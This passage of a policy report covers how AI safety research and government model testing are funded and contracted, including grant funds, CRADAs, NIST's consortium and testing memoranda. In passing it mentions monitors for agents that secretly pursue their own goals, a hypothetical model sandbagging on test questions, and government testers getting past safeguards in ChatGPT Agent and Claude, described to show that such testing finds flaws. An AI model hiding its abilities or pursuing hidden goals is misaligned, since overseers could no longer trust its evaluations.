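OpenAI's share of the first round may have been larger. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as money that "will now be made available" and promised a second round that summer, so the total may have included money for later grants. OpenAI's whole gift went to the first round, so if that round awarded only £20 million, the company's share was 28 per cent. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a web page from later in 2026, said the first round had awarded over £27 million. In that case the average grant was about £450,000, and OpenAI's gift would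 pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

The second round did not open that summer. UK AISI said on the same web page that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists the institute's announcements up to late October 2026, includes neither a second round nor any findings from the first. The lack of findings is unsurprising, since UK AISI announced the awards only in February and recommended that projects last between six months and two years. The missing round is more of a concern because UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again.

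### Funds in which no government chooses

The AI Safety Fund pools company and philanthropic money, and no public body selects its projects. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, with support from Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It had over $10 million. The companies hired a non-profit, the Meridian Institute, to administer the fund, and it started the first round of grants in April 2024, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

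In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began managing the AI Safety Fund itself. In December the forum announced 11 more grants worth over $5 million, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The average grant, about $455,000, is somewhat smaller than the Alignment Project's. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists practical projects, mostly tests and monitoring tools. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could cause large-scale harm.

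These are useful subjects, and the recipients include universities and well-known independent testers. But the fund's independence depended on a contract with one small organisation, and when that organisation closed, control passed to the donors' industry body. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. A government institute can also lose its staff or its independence, as CAISI's troubles in 2026 showed, but it is less likely to hand its grant programme to the companies it tests.

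In June 2026, a newer fund backed by Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA (a public body) and the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity) offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gave sudden bursts of economic activity and new security problems as examples of possible risks. Grants are for up to $1 million over one or two years. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn.

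Schmidt Sciences runs the competition, so neither the developer nor the government administers it, but the funders chose the subject. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, three recent publications inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation. The subject is reasonable, and funders are entitled to support ideas they believe in, but a scientist who thinks all three organisations have misjudged the problem would find it hard to get money from this fund, however fair the reviewers are.

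### What sponsorship does to research

When the Alignment Project began, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* said that the project's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence. Unlike medicine, which has thousands of sponsored studies, AI safety has too few to show whether company money changes their results.

In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a non-profit that summarises medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined evidence from 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices with and without company sponsorship. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report results that favoured the sponsor's product, and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

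The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. The bias probably enters in ways those checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, measure the outcome most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

Sponsors also affect which questions researchers ask. In a 2018 review of 36 studies, Alice Fabbri and colleagues found that companies tend to favour research on products they can sell. Research unrelated to a product then gets little money, even if every funded study is honest.

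The Cochrane percentages do not apply directly to AI safety, because most drug sponsors are paying to test something they hope to sell, whereas a mathematician with an Alignment Project grant is seldom testing OpenAI's products. The medical evidence is more relevant to a project that compares how often different companies' models cheat on tests, since one of those companies might be a donor. The finding about research questions applies more readily. Developers benefit commercially from models that follow instructions reliably, so they have good reason to support alignment research and less reason to support the kind of systemic safety research that UK AISI's first grants paid for.

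Letting a public body choose the projects reduces both problems, particularly if that body also writes the research priorities. It helps further if donors give their money without conditions, have no vote on proposals and cannot delay publication. The Alignment Project has only some of these safeguards, because its donors could score applications and its publication terms vary with the source of the money. No AI fund has yet had to publish a finding that seriously harmed one of its donors, so evidence on whether such safeguards work has to come from an older field.

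### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health. They distrusted each other's science. Each had a reason to prefer certain results, since the EPA regulated exhaust fumes and the companies paid to comply. They agreed to split the institute's core costs roughly equally and to give control to people who worked for neither.

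An independent board runs the institute. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research, and a separate committee that had no part in choosing it reviews the results. The institute then publishes every study with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not the findings suit a sponsor, but does not recommend policies. The EPA and the companies can suggest subjects when the institute writes its five-year plans, so they influence the agenda, but openly and with opposing interests.

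The institute's best-known test came from a study that it had not funded. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After they allowed for smoking and other differences, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26 per cent higher than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Those limits would be expensive for industry, and companies and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The Harvard team had promised its participants confidentiality, so it refused to publish their records but asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

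The institute chose a team that had not worked on either study, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and an expert panel to oversee it. The team first checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates. It found a programming mistake that had lost about 1 per cent of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study, but nothing that changed the conclusion. It then repeated the original calculations and found a 28 per cent difference in death rates.

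Finally, the team tried other statistical methods and looked for explanations that the first researchers might have missed. They still found a link between pollution and death, but it was stronger among people with less education, and in the larger study sulphur dioxide seemed to account for part of the effect. In 2000 the institute, which car makers had helped to fund, published these results, confirming evidence for rules that the car makers had reason to dislike.

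The carmakers Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW financed a separate research group in Europe, with no government as an equal partner. In 2014 the group paid an American laboratory to expose monkeys to exhaust from a Volkswagen, hoping to show that modern diesel cars were clean. The car contained the illegal software that Volkswagen used to reduce emissions during tests. The experiment caused a scandal when it became public in 2018, after the companies had closed the group. A body that answered equally to a regulator would have found it much harder to commission such a study, though one case does not prove that company-only funds fail.

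The Health Effects Institute has two limitations that matter for AI. The reanalysis took about three years and appeared after the EPA had set its limits, and AI developers replace their leading models several times in that period. A trusted institution can also settle a scientific question for most scientists without persuading people who dislike the implications. In 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed data from the same studies, and the first Trump administration later tried to restrict the EPA's use of research whose data were not public.

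The institute could also study air that anyone can measure. An equivalent for AI would need access to each developer's models, and a developer that disliked a finding could cut off both access and money. The Clean Air Act also gave car makers a reason to cooperate. It makes them responsible for showing that their emission controls do not create an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed research that the EPA would accept. Developers that test their models voluntarily have less reason to pay for independent science.

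### Fees instead of gifts

A government can also make companies pay. Under a 1992 law, US drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. In fiscal 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, whether or not the agency approved the drug. Fees now cover around two-thirds of the cost of the agency's drug programme. They are meant to add to public money, and the FDA can collect them only if Congress also provides a minimum amount.

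Every company pays by the same published rules, so none can punish the FDA for an unwelcome decision by withholding its contribution. The agency can hire permanent staff because it knows the money will come. A pooled fund that relies on gifts has neither advantage. The lack of a second round from UK AISI shows how uncertain such programmes can be for researchers.

Companies still have influence when the fees are compulsory. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with companies over what the fees will pay for and how quickly it will work. It now aims to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting them. The companies were paying for faster decisions, and for the first ten years the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring approved drugs for side effects.

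The deadlines may have harmed drug safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the study is weak evidence that fees made drugs less safe, but it is a good reason to be careful about what a fee agreement promises in return for the money.

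If AI developers paid what drug companies pay for a review, about 18 model reviews a year would fund the $84 million version of CAISI that IFP proposed. But developers do not have to submit their models, and a fee would discourage them from doing so. Congress would therefore have to make testing compulsory or charge every large developer whether or not it took part. A charge on every large developer could also fund university research unrelated to any particular model. Either option would turn a cooperative arrangement into something closer to a tax, and would need far more political support than a voluntary fund.

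### The proposed NIST Foundation

The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would make it easier for companies and philanthropists to donate in support of CAISI's work. US agencies must generally pass money they receive to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. The Commerce Department can accept gifts, but it has no separate organisation to raise money for NIST and run joint programmes with donors. The bill would create a non-profit NIST Foundation to do this for NIST and its parts, including CAISI. Members introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in the current one. IFP supports it but calls its passage uncertain.

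IFP expects the foundation to be most useful for work that a government office does badly, such as large fellowship programmes and ambitious partnerships with industry. A fellowship might bring an engineer to CAISI for a year at a salary closer to what a developer pays. IFP still wants Congress to fund CAISI's core work. If donations from developers paid the people who test those developers' models, the tests would lose much of their value.

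Other agencies already have foundations like this, and one case shows the risk of taking company money. In the 2010s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned a $100 million trial of whether a daily alcoholic drink protects against heart disease. Five alcohol companies promised about $67 million of this through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. An internal investigation found that NIH staff had sought the industry's money while still planning the trial, and had hidden these contacts from colleagues. The trial was also too small and too short to detect some likely harms, such as cancer, so it could have found only the benefits. The NIH cancelled it in 2018.

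Passing the money through a foundation did not protect the research, because the donors became involved before the scientists had decided what question to study. A NIST Foundation could avoid this by letting CAISI publish its research plan and choose its reviewers before anyone asks a developer for money. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project followed roughly that order, but only because the company joined late.

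## Cooperative research and development agreements

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory can take money, staff and equipment from a company and work with it on a shared project. CAISI can therefore already accept a developer's money for joint research without a NIST Foundation.

Section 3710a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a CRADA as an agreement between at least one federal laboratory and at least one outside party to carry out specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, either free or for a fee, but it cannot pay its partner. The outside party may contribute any of these resources, as well as money. The definition expressly excludes procurement contracts and, despite the similar name, cooperative agreements.

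### A law made for the opposite problem

Congress created CRADAs in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of October 1986. The economist David Mowery, in *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators*, traced them to the "industrial competitiveness crisis" of the 1980s, when many Americans feared that foreign manufacturers were overtaking their own. Congress wanted American companies to turn the knowledge in government laboratories into products. In 1996 it still described CRADAs as a way to speed up new products by giving businesses help from federal laboratories, in findings reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Technology Innovation* (2021).

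CRADAs also let federal scientists learn the state of the art from industry, as Schacht noted in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, a briefing for Congress. In most fields this was a side benefit, but for an office like CAISI it is the main attraction, because AI companies are ahead of the government.

The ban on paying partners matters a great deal to a university or small charity, which must find its own money for its share of the work, but makes almost no difference to a frontier developer. The ban also stops agencies from using CRADAs to hand out money without the competition that grants and purchases usually involve.

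A laboratory can use its partner's money to hire people for the project, and those people do not count towards the agency's staffing limits. At the $195,000 salary that IFP assumed for CAISI, $1 million a year would pay for five testers before overheads. A small office could grow quickly this way, though it would then depend on the companies that paid.

### Inventions and secrets

If only the partner's employees make an invention, the partner owns it, and the government normally receives a free licence to use it for research and other government purposes. If a laboratory employee makes or helps to make it, the laboratory must offer the partner the option of an exclusive licence in a field of use they agree on beforehand, and the government again keeps a free licence.

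Exclusive licences suit safety research badly, though they make sense for a drug or an engine part, which a company may not develop if rivals can copy it. If a laboratory and a developer invented a reliable way to detect sandbagging, an exclusive licence could stop other developers from using it. The government can make the licence holder share an invention in exceptional circumstances, including when the holder is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need. The need for a method of detecting dangerous AI behaviour might qualify, but the company could appeal and then go to court.

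Congress barred laboratories from ever disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that they obtain from a partner company. A laboratory may also withhold information that the project produces, for up to five years, if that information would have counted as confidential had it come from the company. Several generations of AI models would be superseded in that time. An agency can extend the period to 30 years for subjects such as nuclear technology that take a long time to reach the market.

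The laboratory is not required to withhold these joint findings, so it can promise at the outset to publish them. It should negotiate this before signing, when it has the most bargaining power.

### The terms of NIST's consortium

The largest use of CRADAs in AI safety is a consortium that NIST announced in November 2023 to support CAISI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited organisations to help develop ways to measure whether AI systems, particularly the most advanced ones, are safe and trustworthy. Members would contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or meeting space. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports that more than 600 organisations had sent letters of interest by mid-January 2024. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reported that the members include Microsoft, Google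 and OpenAI.

Each member signs a CRADA with NIST based on a common template. The table compares the main terms of the 2023 template with an ordinary CRADA between a laboratory and one company.

| Subject | Consortium template, 2023 | Ordinary CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Each member pays $1,000 a year | The parties negotiate any payment to the laboratory |
| Effort | Members make reasonable efforts | Usually similar |
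| Control | NIST has the final say | The parties agree on a work plan |
| Publication | 30 days for review beforehand | Usually a similar review |
| Inventions | Go into the public domain | The partner keeps its own and can get an exclusive licence to others |
| Leaving | 30 days' notice, no reason needed | Usually similar |
| National security | No tests of specific models | Allowed if they fit the laboratory's mission |

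The $1,000 annual fee is too small to finance research or buy influence. If 280 members paid it, NIST would receive $280,000 a year, enough for one tester and some overheads. NIST mainly wants help in kind from developers, but the template requires only reasonable efforts to provide it. That standard is fair for research, which can fail however hard people try. But if a developer sent a junior employee to meetings and never offered a model, NIST would struggle to show that the developer had broken the agreement.

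If each member had a veto, hundreds of organisations, several of them direct competitors, could argue for months over a research plan. Giving NIST the final say avoids this. The drawback for members is that NIST can change the purpose of the work after they have joined, as it did in 2026.

The 30-day review gives people time to spot confidential information in a draft. It is short enough that a paper on a current model would still be useful when it came out.

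The consortium differs most from an ordinary CRADA in its rule on inventions. Congress wanted CRADA partners to be able to get exclusive rights, whereas the consortium's members give up those rights so that anyone can use what they invent together. This is better for safety methods, but it gives companies a reason to keep their most valuable ideas out of the consortium. A developer with a promising technique for making models both safer and cheaper to run would probably develop it alone.

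Because members can leave after 30 days, they take little risk by joining, but NIST cannot plan a two-year study around one member's model.

The consortium excludes national security tests, which are some of the work that developers most need a government for. Members can discuss how to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons, but they cannot use the consortium to run such a test on a particular company's model. CAISI arranges those tests through separate agreements with individual developers. The exclusion is reasonable because no developer would want the consortium's 280 organisations, which include its competitors, to see its model fail.

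### The consortium since 2024

The consortium began work in early 2024 with about 200 members and had more than 290 by that December, when they first met in person. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members presented research on how companies could use a standard template to report their handling of risks from generative AI. They also presented efforts to find better ways to evaluate whether models could help with chemical or biological attacks, and an assessment of the difficulties of protecting models against deliberate misuse.

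These subjects were sensible, but it is hard to tell how far the work got. NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". By May 2026 it had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST said some earlier work would continue but the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

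NIST gave the work to six task groups:

- One drafts standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements, which NIST will pass to private standards bodies.
- Another is developing tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in an existing NIST programme.
- A group on evaluation methods will identify the main gaps in the science of testing AI.
- A group working with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, with the aim of making language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.
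- A documentation group will write standard templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- The group on chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting, will share ways of measuring AI's effect on those risks.

At least four of these groups could produce something useful to safety testers, so the work has changed less than the name suggests. But NIST now asks members for different expertise. Its 2023 list included AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and fairness, none of which are on the list in its current call, updated on 20 October 2026. The current list adds security vulnerabilities and keeps evaluation, interpretability and governance, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". NIST has also removed the promise of openness from the call, and now says that it will give members the full list of activities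 and goals.

The consortium may also be taking on some of the security work that the 2023 template ruled out. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the official notice, NIST can choose which members join separate groups for national security research. Those groups would follow extra security rules, which NIST planned to set later.

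Members can say very little about any of this in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, gives a fixed statement that members may make about their participation and says "Any further public statements should not be made." Members may share NIST's own announcements, but must send it drafts of any outside articles, such as op-eds, for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as government approval of their products, but a ban on misleading claims would have done that. The wider rule also makes it harder for members to tell the public if the consortium is achieving nothing or has dropped something important.

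NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that little had been happening before then. The clearest public signs of activity since August are administrative updates on 20 October, when NIST (2024) revised both its list of members and its call for new ones.

### OpenMined: one laboratory and one partner

CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is much narrower than the consortium. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes open-source software for analysing data without its owner having to hand it over. In March 2026 the two signed a CRADA to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the test or the underlying data must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

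A central difficulty in joint testing is that each side has material it does not want to share. CAISI might have questions about chemical weapons that it does not want a developer to train on, and the developer does not want to give CAISI a copy of its model. OpenMined's main software, PySyft, lets a researcher send code to the computer where someone else's data is stored. The owner can check the code before running it, and the researcher receives only the result. The CRADA partners want to apply tools like this to AI evaluations.

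NIST plans to use the findings in voluntary standards and recommendations, including on how to measure whether AI makes workers more productive. The project therefore has uses well beyond safety, though a method that keeps both a test and a model secret would help safety testers most.

NIST's announcement did not mention money or the ownership of inventions. CAISI cannot pay OpenMined under the CRADA, so the non-profit has to cover its own costs or find another funder. CAISI could pay for related work through a separate grant or purchase. OpenMined gives its software away, so exclusive patent rights would probably matter less to it than to an ordinary company.

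### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer and CAISI sign a one-year CRADA to find a way to detect sandbagging. The developer supplies an unreleased model, computing time and two of its engineers. CAISI supplies three testers and a secret set of chemistry questions. The developer also pays CAISI $390,000, which CAISI uses to hire two more testers for the year at $195,000 each, ignoring overheads.

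The developer pays its own engineers, and CAISI cannot reimburse them. Taxpayers pay the three original testers $585,000. The developer's two engineers bring CAISI's team from three to five, but they work for the company whose model they are testing.

CAISI must keep secret whatever it learns about how the model works. The law on CRADAs is much less specific about protecting what the developer learns from CAISI. The two engineers may see CAISI's questions, so the agreement should bar the developer from training on them and say whether the engineers can return to work on the same model afterwards. CAISI could also keep the questions from the engineers, perhaps with software like OpenMined's.

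**Inventions.** After eight months the team finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that appears when the model is hiding an ability. If the two engineers made the discovery alone, the developer can patent it, and the government can normally use it without charge. CAISI could then run the method on other companies' models. If one of CAISI's testers helped, the developer can choose an exclusive licence in the agreed field. CAISI should have kept that field narrow or persuaded the developer to give up the option, as consortium members do. Code that federal employees write as part of their job has no copyright in the United States, but the engineers' code belongs to their employer.

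**Publication.** CAISI drafts a paper reporting that the model hid its ability on 12 per cent of the questions. The agreement copies the consortium's 30-day review, and the developer objects to the paper during that period. It can properly ask CAISI to remove a description of the model's design. It may also argue that the 12 per cent figure is confidential because it would put customers off. CAISI's staff helped to produce the figure, so CAISI can release it unless it has promised not to. If the agreement does not say who owns test results, lawyers may take a long time to settle whether the paper can include the figure.

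The government, too, might want to keep results private, as when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. If a developer then wanted to publicise a good result, its government partner could be unable to confirm it. A clause letting each side publish its own account, after the same review, would reduce the problem.

If the developer gives notice after the dispute, CAISI loses access to the model and the engineers 30 days later, along with any future payments. It keeps what it has learned and its licence to use any invention.

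### Whether CRADAs work

*The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2003), the best-known statistical study of what companies gained, examined 220 industrial laboratories belonging to 115 companies that made chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment or motor vehicles. All of them worked with federal laboratories in some way. Those with a CRADA patented more, spent more of their own companies' money on research and devoted more resources to their federal partners. Where companies worked with federal laboratories without a CRADA, patenting stayed about the same and only government-funded research increased.

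The rise in company-funded research suggests that the agreements added work instead of replacing it. But companies choose whether to sign a CRADA, and those already expanding their research may have been more likely to do so.

In the working-paper version of the study, Adams and colleagues attributed the results to mutual effort. CRADAs had real budgets, and because both sides shared the cost, both had a reason to make the research succeed. This explanation should apply to AI better than the percentages from any manufacturing study. By that reasoning, an agreement in which named engineers spend a year working with named testers is more promising than a consortium whose 280 members each pay $1,000 and promise reasonable efforts.

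Manufacturers went to federal laboratories for knowledge they lacked. An AI developer might need the laboratories' expertise on chemical or biological weapons, but little else. Patents are also a poor measure of success in safety research.

*US federal laboratories and their research partners*, a study of NIST's partnerships from 1978 to 2014, found that CRADA activity moved with the business cycle. A laboratory that uses partners' money to hire permanent staff may therefore struggle to pay them in a recession. The study also found signs that the 1986 law had begun to affect NIST within two or three years.

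Official reviews have been more critical, mainly of delays and of what the public gets for its money. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's scientific advisory body, criticised how long the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories took to finalise CRADAs with companies. Congress had given agencies 30 days to review a contractor-run laboratory's proposed agreement, but the parties must negotiate the work, the money and the patents before that review begins.

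Each member of NIST's consortium must name in its CRADA everyone who takes part, even informally. To add someone, the member needs an amendment, and the new person cannot start until NIST has signed and returned it. In July 2026 NIST said it would deal with new team members only after finishing the current round of amendments. An engineer waiting to be added by a frontier developer might have moved to another project by then.

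A CRADA also costs the government money, even though none goes to the partner. In 2002 Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that Energy Department laboratories had greatly reduced their use of CRADAs after the department ended the special funding for them. In 2009 the GAO found that the department could not tell how well its laboratories were transferring technology, because it had no department-wide goals for this and lacked reliable data. CAISI could avoid this later problem with little effort by recording what each agreement was meant to produce and publishing whether it did.

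The most instructive review of CRADA costs is the GAO's 2003 report on the cancer drug Taxol. The US National Cancer Institute had tested the drug but could not patent the compound because it was already known. In 1991 it signed a CRADA that gave the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb exclusive use of the government's clinical data. Taxol became one of the world's best-selling cancer drugs. According to the GAO, NIH had spent $484 million on Taxol research and received $35 million in royalties, while the company's sales of the drug had reached $9 billion. The drug helped many patients, and the company paid for much of its development, but the government had charged little for very valuable data. A government laboratory that lets a single AI developer use its unpublished results on biological risks could also charge too little for them, even if no patent is involved.

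Asking for more in return can drive companies away. In 1989 NIH began requiring partners to charge a reasonable price for drugs developed under its CRADAs. Companies objected, and NIH dropped the rule in 1995 after concluding that it discouraged useful research. The number of agreements then rose sharply, partly because NIH also introduced a simpler type of CRADA for sharing research materials. Drug companies had refused NIH's conditions even though they wanted what it offered, and frontier AI developers need a government laboratory less than those companies did. CAISI should therefore choose its conditions carefully and put the right to publish ahead of a share in patents.

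### Company money and independence

The strongest objection to using CRADAs for safety testing is that they let an agency hire staff with a partner's money. A tester whose salary comes from a developer has a reason not to upset that developer, and so does the manager who would have to dismiss the tester if the money stopped. CAISI's budget is so small that even a modest payment could create this dependence.

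The law offers limited protection against conflicts of interest. Congress requires agencies that use CRADAs to review their rules on these conflicts, especially where current or former employees negotiate agreements or licences. Such rules can stop an official from arranging a deal that benefits a future employer. They do little when an office has no improper relationships but needs one company's money to pay its staff.

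A laboratory that refused all funding and technical help from the developer would be more independent, but its results might be less accurate. A laboratory with too few people may miss a danger that a larger, partly company-funded team would find, and testers hired under a CRADA still work for the laboratory and take instructions from it. The developer's engineers can also point out when a test has gone wrong, for example because the testers set up the model badly and so underestimated what it could do.

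The objection is much stronger when a developer pays for the staff who judge whether its new model is safe to release than when it pays for staff to build a better test. Other scientists can examine a test and decide whether it is any good, but outsiders usually cannot check a judgement about release, because the model is private and some of the evidence may be secret. CAISI could accept company money for building tests and use only publicly funded staff to judge models. It could also ask for the full amount in advance, so that a developer could not stop paying halfway through a project, and publish how much each company gave.

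These precautions would not make CAISI fully independent of developers. In the worked example, the company could do more damage by withdrawing its model than by withdrawing its $390,000, and it could still withdraw the model if the government paid all the laboratory's salaries.

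## Memoranda for model testing and joint research

Most government testing of frontier models is done under a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which is looser than a CRADA. An MoU states in writing what two parties intend to do together, but usually doesn't legally oblige them to do it. Britain and the United States have both used MoUs to examine models before their public release, a practice called pre-deployment testing.

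If a developer signs a non-binding memorandum and then hands over its model late, or never, the government cannot sue. Signing still has practical benefits. Lawyers and engineers can settle secrecy rules and secure connections months before a model is ready, so testers don't spend the short time before a release on paperwork. Researchers on both sides get their managers' permission to spend time on the work. A company that has announced its cooperation will also find it embarrassing to stop, at least while journalists are paying attention.

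### Britain and Google DeepMind

The best public example is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs UK AISI, published it in full. The agreement is voluntary and lasts 36 months from the final signature, so it should run until about December 2028.

Under the memorandum, Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. It will also share information about signs that AI progress is speeding up, effects on the economy and new security risks. The memorandum does not define priority access, so it could mean a week with a finished model or months with early versions. It also does not specify whether testers can examine a model's internal workings or switch off its safeguards, or who may publish the findings. Separate contracts may cover some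 of this, since the memorandum leaves any binding agreements between the two sides in force.

Neither side commits any money. The text also rules out any advantage or disadvantage for Google in competing for government contracts. That clause matters because much of the rest of the text is about Google's products. Google will explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments, try to develop another based on England's school curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its AI tools for research.

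The procurement clause should reassure Google's rivals, but it does not remove the government's conflict of interest. A department that hopes to get classroom software from a company has a reason to be lenient when one of the department's institutes finds a dangerous flaw in that company's models. Keeping testing and product deals in separate documents would make that pressure easier to resist.

The two sides put their research plans in a second memorandum, announced the same day. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the partners would publish together. They named three topics: monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, AI's social and emotional effects on its users, and its effects on the economy.

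The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions data and ideas but not models, and lists only the first and third subjects as starting points. The difference may mean nothing, but neither announcement includes the memorandum, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind has agreed to share its models for research or only hopes to.

### CAISI's agreements

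CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first memoranda in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the office would receive major new models before and after release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and give them feedback with its British counterpart.

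In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the work with OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

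NIST announced all five agreements but did not release their texts. As the table shows, the public knows much less about them than about the British agreement.

| Term | Britain and Google DeepMind, 2025 | CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding | Described as memoranda; wording unpublished | Described as agreements; wording unpublished |
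| Length | 36 months | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Access to models | "Priority technical access" | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Research | Joint work on safety, security and resilience | Joint work on measuring and reducing risks | "Targeted research" on capabilities and security |
| Money | None committed | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Publishing results | Not covered | Unpublished | Unpublished |
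| Leaving | Not covered, but nothing obliges either side to stay | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The most important missing information is what happens after a bad test result. Outsiders do not know whether a developer must wait for CAISI's findings before releasing a model, whether it can stop CAISI from publishing them, or what changed in the renegotiation. Some secrecy is reasonable, for instance about how a company protects an unreleased model. But the British text contains nothing that would help a competitor or an attacker, and CAISI could release similar general terms while keeping technical details in a private annex.

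### One test from hand-over to repair

Before a test, the developer and the government agree on which risks to examine and how the testers will access the model. Developers often give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Suppose a model with its safeguards on refuses 98 out of 100 dangerous chemistry questions. This shows the testers that the refusals mostly work, but not how many of the questions the model could answer correctly. If it answers 70 correctly without safeguards, they can estimate how much it would help a criminal who got around the refusals or a foreign spy who stole the model.

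Specialists from elsewhere in the US government may join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The testers then report to the developer, which decides what to change.

OpenAI described one such test in September 2025. Its product ChatGPT Agent could browse websites and operate a computer on a customer's behalf, so a security flaw might expose the customer's accounts. That July, OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they attacked it once it was on sale. They found two flaws, which OpenAI's engineers at first thought were harmless because of other defences. CAISI's testers then got past those defences about half the time. A real attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the customer on any website the customer had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one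 business day of receiving the report.

This is good evidence that CAISI's testing caught something the company would have missed, since its own engineers had looked at the flaws and dismissed them. It also supports giving testers more time before a release, because CAISI had seen the product early but found the flaws only after customers had started using it.

### What the tests have found

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the UK AISI testers access to prototypes of the safeguards and other material that it doesn't share with customers. The testers sent more than a dozen reports, and in response OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its rules and trained its filters further.

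Anthropic published its own account in the same month. CAISI and UK AISI had tested several versions of the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with weapons, and had found ways around them. One was so general that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of patching it. The company concluded that testers find more with deep, repeated access than in a single check before release.

Both companies chose what to include, and they described flaws they had fixed. Their accounts show that government testers can find flaws developers miss, but not how often developers decide to leave a reported flaw unfixed.

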